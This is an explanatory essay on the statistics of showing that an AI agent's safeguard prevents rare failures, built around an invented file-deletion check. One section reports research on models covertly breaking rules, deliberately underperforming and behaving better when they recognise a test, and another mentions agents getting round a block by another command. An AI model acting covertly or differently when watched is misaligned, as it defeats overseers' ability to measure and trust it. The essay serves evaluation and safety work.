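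Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use Type S and M error calculations, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. This surprised Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after collecting data. The calculation is most useful before the test, when the team can still change the design. It would have shown that, with 1,000 tasks per arm, any significant result would greatly exaggerate the effect unless the agent failed much more often than expected. After the test, a wide interval around the estimate gives much of the same warning without assuming a true effect.

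### Runs that aren't independent

All of these calculations assume that each task is a fresh draw. Suppose the invented team took its 1,000 tasks from 100 code repositories, ten from each. Tasks from the same repository share build scripts and folder layouts, so a script that provokes a stray deletion in one task may well do so in others. The ten tasks then carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent tasks that would carry as much information:

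effective sample size = tasks ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of tasks per repository, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same repository, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 1,000 tasks give about as much information as 526 independent ones.

Putting 526 into the rule of three would raise the upper bound from 0.30% to 0.57%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups of tasks. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 0.43%. Both figures depend on a correlation that the team can't estimate for deletions, because two failures are too few.

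Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how strongly results cluster in two AI tests. One consists of school mathematics problems built from templates, each repeated many times with different names and numbers. A small model's results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten.

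The other test, SWE-bench Verified, is closer to the invented team's work because it uses coding tasks from 12 repositories. The correlation there was much weaker, about 0.03 for a typical system. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu found that a team can plan for this loss using earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. But these correlations are for whether agents complete ordinary tasks. Stray deletions could cluster much more, especially if a particular script tends to cause them.

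Rerunning tasks has the same drawback. If the team ran 100 tasks ten times each, it would have 1,000 runs but might learn little more about other tasks than it would from running each task once. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied whether AI agents try to take forbidden actions, such as opening patient records without permission. They ran every scenario three times in each configuration and acknowledged that treating the repeats as independent made their test overconfident. When they kept one run from each configuration at random, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant.

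A report should also make clear whether it counts tasks or runs. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many responses were judged that way. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced such a response, but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

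Correcting for correlation is difficult when there are few groups. Clustered standard errors, a common fix, widen the interval to allow for related questions. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the intervals were still too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every size. No correction can recover much information from two failures that had a common cause. If the same faulty build script caused both of the invented team's deletions, they are closer to one independent observation than two.

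### When the grader makes mistakes

The team can detect a stray deletion by comparing the disk before and after each task, so its counts are probably right. Detecting other failures, such as misleading the user or exceeding instructions, requires judgement, and developers often give that job to a second model. When failures are rare, even a low error rate in the second model's grading can make the count badly wrong.

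Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs. With a true failure rate of 0.2%, the expected counts in 1,000 runs are as follows.

| | Without the safeguard | With a safeguard that halves failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Real failures flagged | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All flagged runs | 6.8 | 5.9 |

Without the safeguard, only about 27% of flagged runs are real failures. The safeguard halves the failures but not the false alarms, so flagged runs fall by just 13%. To detect that smaller fall with 80% power, the team would need about 123,500 tasks per arm instead of 23,500.

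The same problem affects medical tests for rare conditions. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives one false alarm in 13,000 people without the condition, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. Missing some real cases has much less effect on this share, which falls only from 4.9% to 4.5% if the test catches 90% of cases instead of all of them.

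A developer might check the grader on 1,000 harmless runs and find no false alarms. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, more than the true failure rate. High agreement with human graders isn't reassuring either, because if failures occur in 0.2% of runs, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect one 99.8% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira found 97.1% agreement between their automatic scoring of refusals and a language model's, which was good enough for the common behaviour they were measuring.

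Arawjo advises researchers never to run significance tests directly on a language model's scores, because even a judge that agreed closely with people produced too many false positives. Arawjo instead recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random sample and researchers use those grades to estimate the judge's errors and adjust the result. This works well when the sample contains enough examples of both outcomes. But at a failure rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 100 runs has only an 18% chance of including at least one failure, so it gives almost no information about how many failures the judge misses.

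For rare failures, it is easier to have people read every flagged run, because only about seven runs per 1,000 are flagged. Reliable readers remove the false alarms, so a true halving of the failure rate again appears as a halving. The grader still misses one failure in ten, which raises the required number of tasks only modestly, to about 26,000 per arm. The readers shouldn't know which arm a run came from. They should also check whether the safeguard changes what the grader flags, since a message such as "deletion blocked" might lead the grader to report a failure that the safeguard prevented.

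A count of zero deserves the same scrutiny. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If the invented team had relied on the agent's summary of each task, it could have recorded zero deletions even if some had occurred, because the agent never mentioned them.

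### What the result leaves open

The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two failure rates runs from 0, which would mean that the check prevents every failure, to about 5.3, which would mean that it makes failures more than five times as common. A useless check would have a ratio of 1, but that is only one of the values in the interval, so the p-value of 0.50 is not evidence that the check is useless.

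Altman and Bland warned in 1995 that p-values may mislead when risks are small, because the confidence intervals are likely to be wide. They also cited a review of 71 medical trials from 1978 and 1979, none of which had found a significant difference. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. A similar sample from 1988 was no better.

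Cartagena and Teixeira faced the same problem when they tested whether rules that block an agent's forbidden actions also discourage the agent from attempting them. They found no significant change in any of six models. With about 252 runs per group, they could reliably detect only a change of at least 10 to 13 percentage points. They reported that limit and said they couldn't rule out a smaller effect.

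To conclude that the invented check does little, the team would need an interval narrow enough to exclude any benefit worth having. If it ran 23,500 tasks per arm and saw 47 failures in each, the interval for the effect would extend from about 35% fewer failures to about 53% more. The team could then say that the check almost certainly doesn't halve failures, but it couldn't rule out that the check prevents a quarter of them.

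## Indirect evidence of a benefit

The invented team can't run 23,500 tasks per arm, but with fewer resources it can stage deletions to see whether its check stops them, replay old accidents, or compare the months before and after the release. These methods give indirect evidence, meaning evidence of a benefit other than a controlled count of natural failures with and without the safeguard. Each kind needs an assumption to connect it to real use, and what the team may write depends on how well it can defend that assumption.

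### Planted failures

A planted failure is one that the testers cause on purpose. The team could write 200 commands that delete files outside the workspace, run them in a disposable copy of a project, and count how many the check blocks. In an afternoon, the team would get a hundred times as many failures as it got from the 1,000-task test. Suppose these are the results.

| Planted deletion | Commands | Blocked |
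|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path outside the workspace | 190 | 188 |
| Link inside the workspace that leads outside it | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 192 |

The check blocked 96% of the commands, but that figure depends on the mix of commands the team chose. If half of all natural stray deletions went through links, the same check would block only about 69% of them. This estimate is rough because the test included only ten link commands, and the 95% interval for the share of link commands blocked runs from 12% to 74%. The team should publish every row so that readers who expect a different mix can recalculate the figure.

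To estimate the benefit, the team has to multiply the blocking rate by the failure rate without the check. At 2 failures per 1,000 tasks, a check that blocks 96% of them would prevent about 1.9. But the interval for that failure rate ran from 0.2 to 7.2 per 1,000 tasks, so the check might prevent anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 failures per 1,000 tasks.

Developers of the largest models rely heavily on staged tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members measure how many harmful requests a classifier catches, use language models to write varied test cases, and hire outsiders to try to defeat a safeguard. It warns that the findings may depend significantly on how closely the test resembles real use. Many developers therefore give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so the results err on the side of caution. This is harder to do for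 accidents, because nobody knows in advance which ones are difficult.

The team can report that the check blocked 192 of the 200 deletions they staged, including 4 of the 10 made through links. To claim that the check prevents 96% of accidental deletions, the team would have to show that the staged deletions resemble accidental ones.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the team restores the files and settings as they were just before a real accident, runs the same command with the check switched on, and sees whether the check blocks it. Replaying the two failures in the 1,000-task test would show directly whether the check would have stopped those commands, which the clean second runs could not show.

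The replay ends at the block, but a real agent might then give up, ask the user, or delete the files with a different command that the check doesn't recognise. The team can find out what it does by letting the agent continue from the block a few dozen times. Incident reports also cover only the accidents that somebody noticed, so the set won't include the deletion of a file that hasn't been missed yet.

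A team can't test a safeguard on the same incidents it used to design the safeguard. OpenAI made Codex verify the target of a deletion after users reported lost files, often because the model had redefined the HOME setting. If OpenAI replayed those reports and the new check blocked every deletion, that would show that the check works as the engineers intended, but it would be little evidence that the check prevents other kinds of mistakes. Teams usually solve this problem by setting some incidents aside before they design the safeguard. If many incidents share a cause, splitting them at random is risky because the same mistake then appears in both sets, so it works better to split them by date or by cause. If the safeguard misses a reserved incident and the team changes the safeguard to catch it, that incident can't count as a test again because the team has now used it in the design.

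The invented team wrote its check before it ran the 1,000 tasks, so its two failures are a fair but tiny replay set. Blocking two out of two is consistent with a check that misses up to 78% of such deletions. Blocking ten out of ten would lower that limit to 26%. The team could truthfully write that its check "would have blocked both of the deletions we observed" if it also says there were only two.

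### Showing that the safeguard runs

The simplest demonstration is to put a dummy file outside the workspace, tell the agent to delete it, and confirm that the check fires. This rules out the possibility that the check never fires, which the 1,000-task test could not do. The demonstration has to use the version and settings that customers have. A team could repeat it every day to catch any update that disables the check.

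A mechanism that works can still fail to prevent harm, as a trial of smoke alarms showed. *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms* (DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) describes a randomised trial across forty electoral wards in inner London, in which researchers handed out more than 20,000 alarms. They hoped to repeat the success of a programme in Oklahoma City credited with an 80% fall in hospitalisations and deaths from fire injuries, according to HealthDay's *Study: Free Smoke Alarms Don't Cut Fire Deaths* (2002).

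In the trial, the rate of fire injuries was 1.3 times as high with the free alarms as without them. The 95% interval ran from 0.9 to 1.9, which includes a reduction of about 10% at most. The alarms themselves were probably not defective, but most people had either not installed them or not maintained them. In a sample of homes the researchers checked, 16% of those offered alarms had a working one, compared with 17% of the others.

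The same thing would happen to the invented check if users switched it off because it annoyed them. So a team that demonstrates the mechanism should also report the share of real sessions in which the safeguard was running. If users switch it off mainly for long and risky jobs, even a high share overstates the protection.

### Why blocked actions are not prevented harms

Once the check is in use, it will automatically produce an impressive count of the deletions it has blocked. Suppose the log shows 500 blocks in a month, and the team reviews them.

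| What the team counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocks in the log | 500 |
| Different deletions, counting repeated attempts once | 200 |
| Deletions that the user did not want | 30 |
| Deletions that would have destroyed something the user needed and had not backed up | 12 |
| Deletions that the agent did not then carry out another way | 9 |

The check prevented nine harms. Of the 200 different deletions it blocked, the user wanted 170, so those were false blocks and count as costs. A team that publishes "500 dangerous deletions blocked" is counting false blocks as a benefit, and it could raise the figure by making the check block more deletions that users want. A fall in the count is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have become more careful or the check may have stopped working.

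People have to read the log to find the 9 blocks out of 500 that prevented harm. A random sample of 100 blocks would contain about two of them, too few for a good estimate, so with a log this short they should read all of it. In some cases they will still be guessing about what would have happened without the block. The team can reduce the guesswork by running some tasks on a disposable copy of the user's files, with the check set to record what it would have blocked and let the agent proceed. They can then see any damage the agent does.

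### Making a failure common enough to count

When the safeguard is extra training, developers can sometimes undo the training gradually until the failure becomes common, measure the failure rate there, and use it to calculate the much lower rate with the full training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz's *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026) gives a method for this. In one example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write safer code. The model has to complete a line that compares two secret passwords. An ordinary comparison counts as a failure, because it takes slightly longer for some inputs than for others, which can leak information about the secret. The safe answer is a special function that avoids this.

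Two thousand runs of the model typically contain no failures, with or without the extra training. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to measure both failure rates by counting.

**Amplify.** A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Let p_M be the probability of a token in the original model and p_N its probability after the training. ALE builds a family of in-between and more extreme models with

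log p_α = log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N) − c

where c is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 push past the original model, away from the training, and the failures that the training suppressed become frequent.

**Locate.** ALE is meant to find the upper end of the range of α where the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line. There is often such a range between low values of α, where there are too few failures to count, and high values, where nearly every run fails and the curve flattens. To avoid labeling thousands of answers as safe or unsafe, ALE measures how far each amplified model's output has drifted from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be computed from the token probabilities alone. The drift grows as failures become more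 common and levels off when they are nearly universal, so it roughly tracks the failure curve. In the password example, the method gave α = 4.5.

**Estimate.** The researchers then ran the amplified model 1,024 times at that setting and labelled the answers. 124 of them, or 12.1%, were failures. To extrapolate, they also needed the slope of the line, and they got it from the same 124 answers. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing answers, so its relative growth is the average of their individual growth rates, weighted by how likely each answer is. Drawing answers from the model does the weighting automatically. For each failing answer, the token probabilities show how quickly it becomes more likely as α rises, and the average of these values is the slope. The estimate is

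failure rate at α = 12.1% × e^(slope × (α − 4.5))

If the slope were 1.5, the original model would fail about once in 7,000 runs and the trained one about once in 32,000, a 78% lower rate. Small errors in the slope matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. With a slope of 1.7, the estimated failure rate for the trained model would be only a third as high.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked the method against direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. In 37 cases the estimate was within a factor of three, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Counting alone does much worse on the same budget. In a related set of 49 rates, 1,024 ordinary runs produced no failures for 30 of them. The method's two largest misses, one five times too high and the other eight times too low, came from tests in which the model wrote a whole function instead of one expression.

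Whole functions are harder because they can fail in several ways, and amplification may make the wrong ones common. The method includes a cross-check that reweights each failure by how likely it would be in the model of interest. In one case the amplified model produced none of the failing programs in the direct count, and the cross-check was about 77 times too low. The straight-line estimate for that case happened to be close.

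ALE also sometimes gives no estimate, for example when more than half of the amplified runs fail. The researchers added that rule after seeing a case in which the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, and they did not count that case among the 41. The score of 37 out of 41 therefore makes ALE look slightly better than it is. All the tests used one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

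ALE gives a straight-line estimate only when the slope is positive, and a positive slope always puts the trained model's failure rate below the original's. The method can therefore estimate how much the training helped, but it can never show harm. The validation compared individual failure rates with direct counts, but claiming a benefit requires the ratio between two failure rates.

The invented team can't use ALE, because the team's check sits outside the model and doesn't change the token probabilities. Many companies that build on somebody else's model couldn't use it either, since it requires the full probabilities from both versions. A developer who can use it might write that "on this prompt, we estimate by extrapolation that training cut failures from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 32,000", and give the size of the method's errors in validation.

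### Why failures fall after a bad month

Developers often add a safeguard because something has just gone wrong. They usually see fewer failures afterwards, but they would often see this even if the safeguard did nothing.

Suppose that 100 teams each average 2 failures a month and that months differ only by chance. Any team that has 5 or more failures in a month installs a safeguard, which is useless. The chance of such a month is 5.3%, so about five teams install it. Those teams average 5.4 failures in the bad month and 2 in the next, so the safeguard appears to have prevented 63% of their failures, even though all their figures are correct. The teams that had no failures in the first month got worse in the next, but they had no reason to write a report about it.

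Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Ezra Hauer's *Observational Before-After Studies in Road Safety* (1997) showed how badly it can mislead road engineers, who tend to treat the stretches of road with the worst recent records. *Illustrating Regression to the Mean*, an appendix to a study of collisions between vehicles and wildlife, gives data from 3,699 one-mile stretches of road in Utah, where the overall crash rate hardly changed between 1995–1997 and 1998–2000. Yet the stretches with four crashes in the first period had 14% fewer in the second, and the 2,763 stretches with none in the first period had 431 in total in the second.

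The effect was much larger in the appendix's California data, where stretches of road with one crash in the first three years had 57% fewer crashes in the next three, compared with 12.5% fewer in Utah. One crash was close to the Utah average of 0.84 per stretch over three years but far above the California average of about 0.11, so crashes on the California stretches had further to drop to return to average. Teams that deal with rare AI failures are in a similar position to California, since a single failure may be enough to make them act.

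Hauer's work includes a simple rule for predicting the size of this fall. To predict next period's total for all the sites that had at least k crashes, count this period's crashes at the sites that had at least k + 1. The rule assumes that each site's crashes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a steady rate, but the rate may differ between sites. For a site with average m, the Poisson formula gives

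j × P(j crashes) = m × P(j − 1 crashes)

When we add this up over every j from k + 1 upwards, the left side becomes the expected number of crashes this period at sites with at least k + 1 crashes. The right side becomes m times the chance that the site had at least k crashes, which is what sites with at least k should contribute next period.

In California, the stretches of road with two or more crashes in the first period had 644 crashes in total. Those with three or more had 350, so the rule predicts 350 crashes for the larger group in the next period. That group had 342. An engineer who had put an ineffective sign on each of its stretches could have claimed a 47% reduction, even though crashes across the whole set rose by 14%.

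Published evaluations have often made this mistake. *Evaluations of road accident blackspot treatment* (1997) found that the more such distortions a study accounted for, the smaller the improvement it attributed to treating dangerous spots. Elvik (2002) concluded that before-and-after studies that control for nothing else "should never be trusted". Some safeguards still show a benefit in better-controlled studies. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) attributes a 36% reduction in casualties to mobile speed cameras in North Yorkshire and York after allowing for regression to the mean and the general trend.

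### Fairer comparisons over time

The easiest remedy is to wait before installing the safeguard. If the five unlucky teams had first recorded one more month, that month would have averaged 2 failures, and so would the month after installation. A team that can't leave users unprotected for a month can use a longer history instead, as long as that history doesn't end with the incident that prompted the safeguard.

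*Illustration of Regression to the Mean*, a guide for road engineers, recommends using several years of data, comparison groups and a method called empirical Bayes. A comparison group must have had the same bad luck as the treated group. If the five teams compared themselves with the other 95, they would overstate the safeguard's benefit even more, because those 95 averaged only 1.8 failures in the first month and would average 2 in the next. The right comparison is with teams that also had five or more failures but did not install the safeguard.

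Empirical Bayes corrects for luck by calculation. As Persaud and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of empirical Bayes and full Bayes approaches*, describe it, researchers combine a treated site's own record with a prediction based on similar untreated sites. The result is an estimate of what would have happened without the treatment, and they compare it with what did happen. Suppose the teams' true averages differ, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The weight on the group's average is then 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds, and a team that had 5 failures should expect

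(2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 5) = 3

If it then has 2 failures, the estimated benefit of the safeguard is a fall from 3 to 2, not from 5 to 2. The US Federal Highway Administration describes this approach as the current state of the practice. It requires records from enough similar sites, and few AI developers publish comparable records.

A staggered introduction lets the company account for changes that affect every team, such as a new version of the model. The company switches on the safeguard for 20 of the 100 teams each month, in random order, until all of them have it after five months. Each month it compares the teams that have the safeguard with those still waiting. Starting with the teams that have the worst records may well be kinder, but regression to the mean would then distort the comparison again.

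Random assignment is better still, because it balances luck as well as the differences that nobody thought to measure. With 50 teams in each group, the company should expect about 100 failures a month in the group without the safeguard. If the safeguard halves the rate, the other group will have about 50, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. That would be direct evidence of a benefit, which individual teams had too few failures to get on their own.

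### When the model recognises the test

Random assignment doesn't help if the model behaves differently in tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. To reduce it, the researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

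The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Covert actions were common before the training, so the researchers didn't have the invented team's trouble measuring a difference. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made them act covertly less often. The researchers said they couldn't rule out that awareness of the tests explained part of the fall.

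An invented case shows how large that part could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the runs it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests. Before training, it recognises 20% of the tests, so the measured rate is 8.1%. Training leaves its behaviour in both situations unchanged but makes it recognise 95% of the tests. The measured rate drops to about 1%, an apparent improvement of 88%, but the model is no safer in real use. The study doesn't show that this happened to o3, but the measured rates alone can't rule it out, and neither could a larger test of the same kind.

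The same doubt applies to a count of zero. Reichherzer and colleagues note that one evaluation in the anti-scheming study found no misgrading by the trained o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, that puts the misgrading rate below about 0.11%, but only in situations that look to the model like that evaluation. Amplification has the same limit because it estimates the failure rate only on the test prompt.

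Researchers can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Building the test from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its internal coding work, gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Recognition matters less for the invented team, because its check examines the command and blocks it whatever the agent believes. It could still distort the team's estimate of how often the agent attempts a stray deletion. If the agent is more careful in tests, it will attempt more stray deletions in real use than the two failures in 1,000 tasks suggest.

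## Whether to state a benefit that has not been verified

The invented team has seen two failures without its check and none with it. The check has blocked 192 of 200 staged deletions. One engineer wants the release notes to include the sentence "The check prevents accidental deletions." This benefit is unverified, though nothing the team has found contradicts it and most software developers would probably bet that it's real. There are serious arguments for and against publishing the sentence.

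### Asserting what one doesn't know

Philosophers disagree about when a person may assert something without qualification. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for this rule, most of which comes from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is usually a fair reply to an assertion, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing anything. A speaker who answers "well, probably" has replaced the claim with a weaker one. It also sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", although both halves could be true. "The check prevents accidental deletions, but we don't know whether it does" sounds just as bad, and a team that hasn't verified the benefit would have to admit the second half.

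On this view, even a very high probability isn't enough to justify stating something flatly. A ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, yet many people think it's wrong to say flatly before the draw that it will. The team has much weaker grounds for saying that the check lowers the failure rate. Its results gave that a probability of about 87.5% under one prior and 75% under another.

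Many philosophers consider Williamson's rule too strict. Some require only that the assertion be true, and others that the speaker have good reason to believe it. Sanford Goldberg lets the standard vary with what speaker and audience can reasonably expect of each other. The disagreement may make little difference to the team. It can't apply the truth rule, because it doesn't know whether the sentence is true. The staged deletions give it good reason to believe that the check blocks many deletion commands, but less reason to believe that users will lose fewer files. Readers of the release notes will presumably expect that somebody tested the sentence, so Goldberg's standard would probably be fairly high here.

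### What happens if the claim is wrong

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on how much harm it would do if it were false. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) compares two claims that a factory might make from a sample: that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The drug claim needs much stronger evidence. No amount of evidence makes either claim certain, so someone must decide how much is enough, and Rudner argued that this decision is partly ethical. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

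A false claim about a safeguard can do harm by encouraging people to take more risk. Suppose a user gives the agent 100 tasks a month on a computer whose files have no backup. At 2 failures per 1,000 tasks, the user should expect a stray deletion about once every five months. After reading that the check prevents accidental deletions, the user gives the agent 500 such tasks a month. If the check halves the failure rate, the user should now expect a deletion every two months, even though the check works. With a check that prevents half of all failures, the user loses more files than before once the number of risky tasks more than doubles. The number would have to rise more than 25-fold if the check prevents 96% of failures, while any increase does harm if it prevents none.

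A team can set a rough probability threshold for making a claim. If it thinks making a false claim is k times as bad as withholding a true one, it should make the claim only when the probability that it's true is above k ÷ (k + 1). With k = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the team should make the claim under the prior that gave 87.5% but not under the one that gave 75%. With k = 9, the threshold is 90%, and the team should withhold the claim under both. Testing the check can't determine k, because k depends on how the team weighs one user's lost files against another user's missed protection.

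*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses the same trade-off in studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter threshold for statistical significance makes researchers less likely to blame a harmless dose but more likely to clear a harmful one. They can reduce both errors only with a larger or better experiment. If the invented team sets a strict standard, users will trust fewer useless checks, but more useful checks will go unused. Inductive risk is therefore a reason to be cautious about the claim without setting the standard impossibly high.

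One objection is that scientists should report the probability and let other people weigh the consequences. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This is true but doesn't prove much, since a reader can do far more with "somewhere between 75% and 87.5%, depending on the prior" than with "it works". Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends a strengthened version of it for scientists who advise governments.

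Douglas's better reply is that researchers make risky choices long before they calculate a probability, and that readers usually never hear about them. Suppose one of the team's two deletions removed only a cache, a store of temporary files that the software rebuilds on its own. The result is two against none if the team counts that deletion as a failure, and one against none if it doesn't. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only the final table can't tell that the team made one. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that recent criticism defeats some versions of the argument from inductive risk. They maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle, and the decision about the cache is a small example.

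### Claims that no result could refute

Some benefit claims are too vague to refute. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a computer system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the attack may simply not have happened yet. So no observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security. To refute the claim that a password must be longer than six characters, for example, one would need a password of six characters or fewer that is known to be secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show the password is secure.

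A softer claim, that a measure "improves security", has much the same weakness. Suppose that people who use the measure fare the same as people who don't. A defender of the measure can say that it's a second line of defence that hasn't been needed yet, or that attackers may have found an easier way in for now. The attack may also be too rare for a study to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. Any of these replies may be correct, but if a defender can always explain away equal results, no result could count against the measure.

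Herley mainly worries that security measures then pile up, because new information can always justify adding one but never removing one, and nobody can rank them by how much they help. For example, someone who followed the advice to use a different password for every account would have to memorise 4,525 random bits for 100 accounts with moderately strong passwords, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. The waste is greatest when a measure has a recurring cost, as the invented check does. If the check is useless and nobody can ever show this, users will keep paying for 2,400 extra tokens per task.

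Herley's argument applies to accidents too, since only one of the three excuses involves an attacker. The remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. "The check makes the agent safer" doesn't do this. "The check blocks every deletion outside the workspace" is bolder and better to test, because a single counterexample refutes it. The team's staged tests produced eight counterexamples, six of them through links. "The check at least halves stray deletions on tasks like ours" is also testable, but a fair test would take about 25,500 tasks per arm.

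*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop as theories do in Karl Popper's account of science, with each counterexample forcing an improvement. The invented team could follow this advice for the claim about which commands the check blocks, since anyone can look for counterexamples on a disposable copy of their files. The method is less suited to a claim about lost files, because counterexamples would arrive slowly and each would mean that someone had lost work. One lost file also wouldn't refute a claim that the check makes such losses rarer.

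### Favourable wording

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues measured how often medical researchers make an unconvincing result sound good. They looked through 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified main result that was not statistically significant. Two readers checked each of the 72 for spin, which the study defined as reporting that, whatever the motive, highlights the treatment's benefit despite the main result or distracts from that result.

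| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 | 18.0% | 10.0% to 28.9% |
| Abstract, results | 27 | 37.5% | 26.4% to 49.7% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 | 58.3% | 46.1% to 69.8% |
| Main text, results | 21 | 29.2% | 19.0% to 41.1% |
| Main text, discussion | 31 | 43.1% | 31.4% to 55.3% |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 | 50.0% | 38.0% to 62.0% |

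Spin was more common in the conclusions than in the results, both in the abstract and in the main text. In 17 reports, the abstract's conclusions dealt only with how effective the treatment was. Spin was most common in the abstract, and many readers read only that. These are medical trials from one month in 2006, so the percentages don't apply to AI developers, but a developer who has spent months on a safeguard has similar reasons to hope it works.

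Spin affects experts as well. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a later experiment with 300 clinicians, many of whom ran or reviewed trials themselves. Each received the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result wasn't significant. Half, chosen at random, received a version with spin and rated the treatment as more beneficial than the others did.

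AI companies sometimes make a claim more favourable just by omitting a qualification. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety policies, all published by early 2025, and added the qualifications they thought were missing. Anthropic had written that its "ASL-2" set of protections was "appropriate for all of our current models". The reviewers inserted "we believe", which turns a statement about the protections into one about the company's opinion, which was all that Anthropic could vouch for. Claims about the benefits of AI safeguards also have a poor record. In 2025, researchers retested a dozen published defences for language models and found most of them far weaker than first reported.

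### What silence costs

The arguments so far favour leaving out the engineer's sentence. But if the team reports only a 6% rise in tokens, a manager comparing options may well treat the unknown benefit as zero and leave the check off. One way to avoid this mistake is a break-even calculation, which finds the smallest benefit that would justify the cost.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained why silence is easy to misread. People assume that a speaker is cooperating and saying as much as the situation requires, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor is asked for a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy. The professor writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because the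 professor must know how good he is and has chosen not to say.

Readers also expect a developer to know whether its own safeguard works. If a report covers cost in detail and leaves out the benefit, they may conclude that the team looked for a benefit and found none. But the engineer's sentence breaks another of Grice's rules, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." The team can follow both rules, because a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. If the report says that the team tested for a benefit but the test was too small to detect one, readers no longer have to guess why the report doesn't claim one.

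If a team doesn't report its failure counts, other researchers also can't pool them with their own. Suppose ten teams test similar checks on 1,000 tasks per arm, and each gets the invented team's result. Together they have 20 failures without the checks and none with them. If the checks did nothing, all 20 failures would fall in the same arm about once in 524,000 such experiments. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two failure rates is 0 to 5.3 for one team but 0 to 0.20 for all ten, so the checks prevent at least about 80% of failures on those tasks. This calculation assumes that the checks and tasks are similar and that the teams count the same things as failures.

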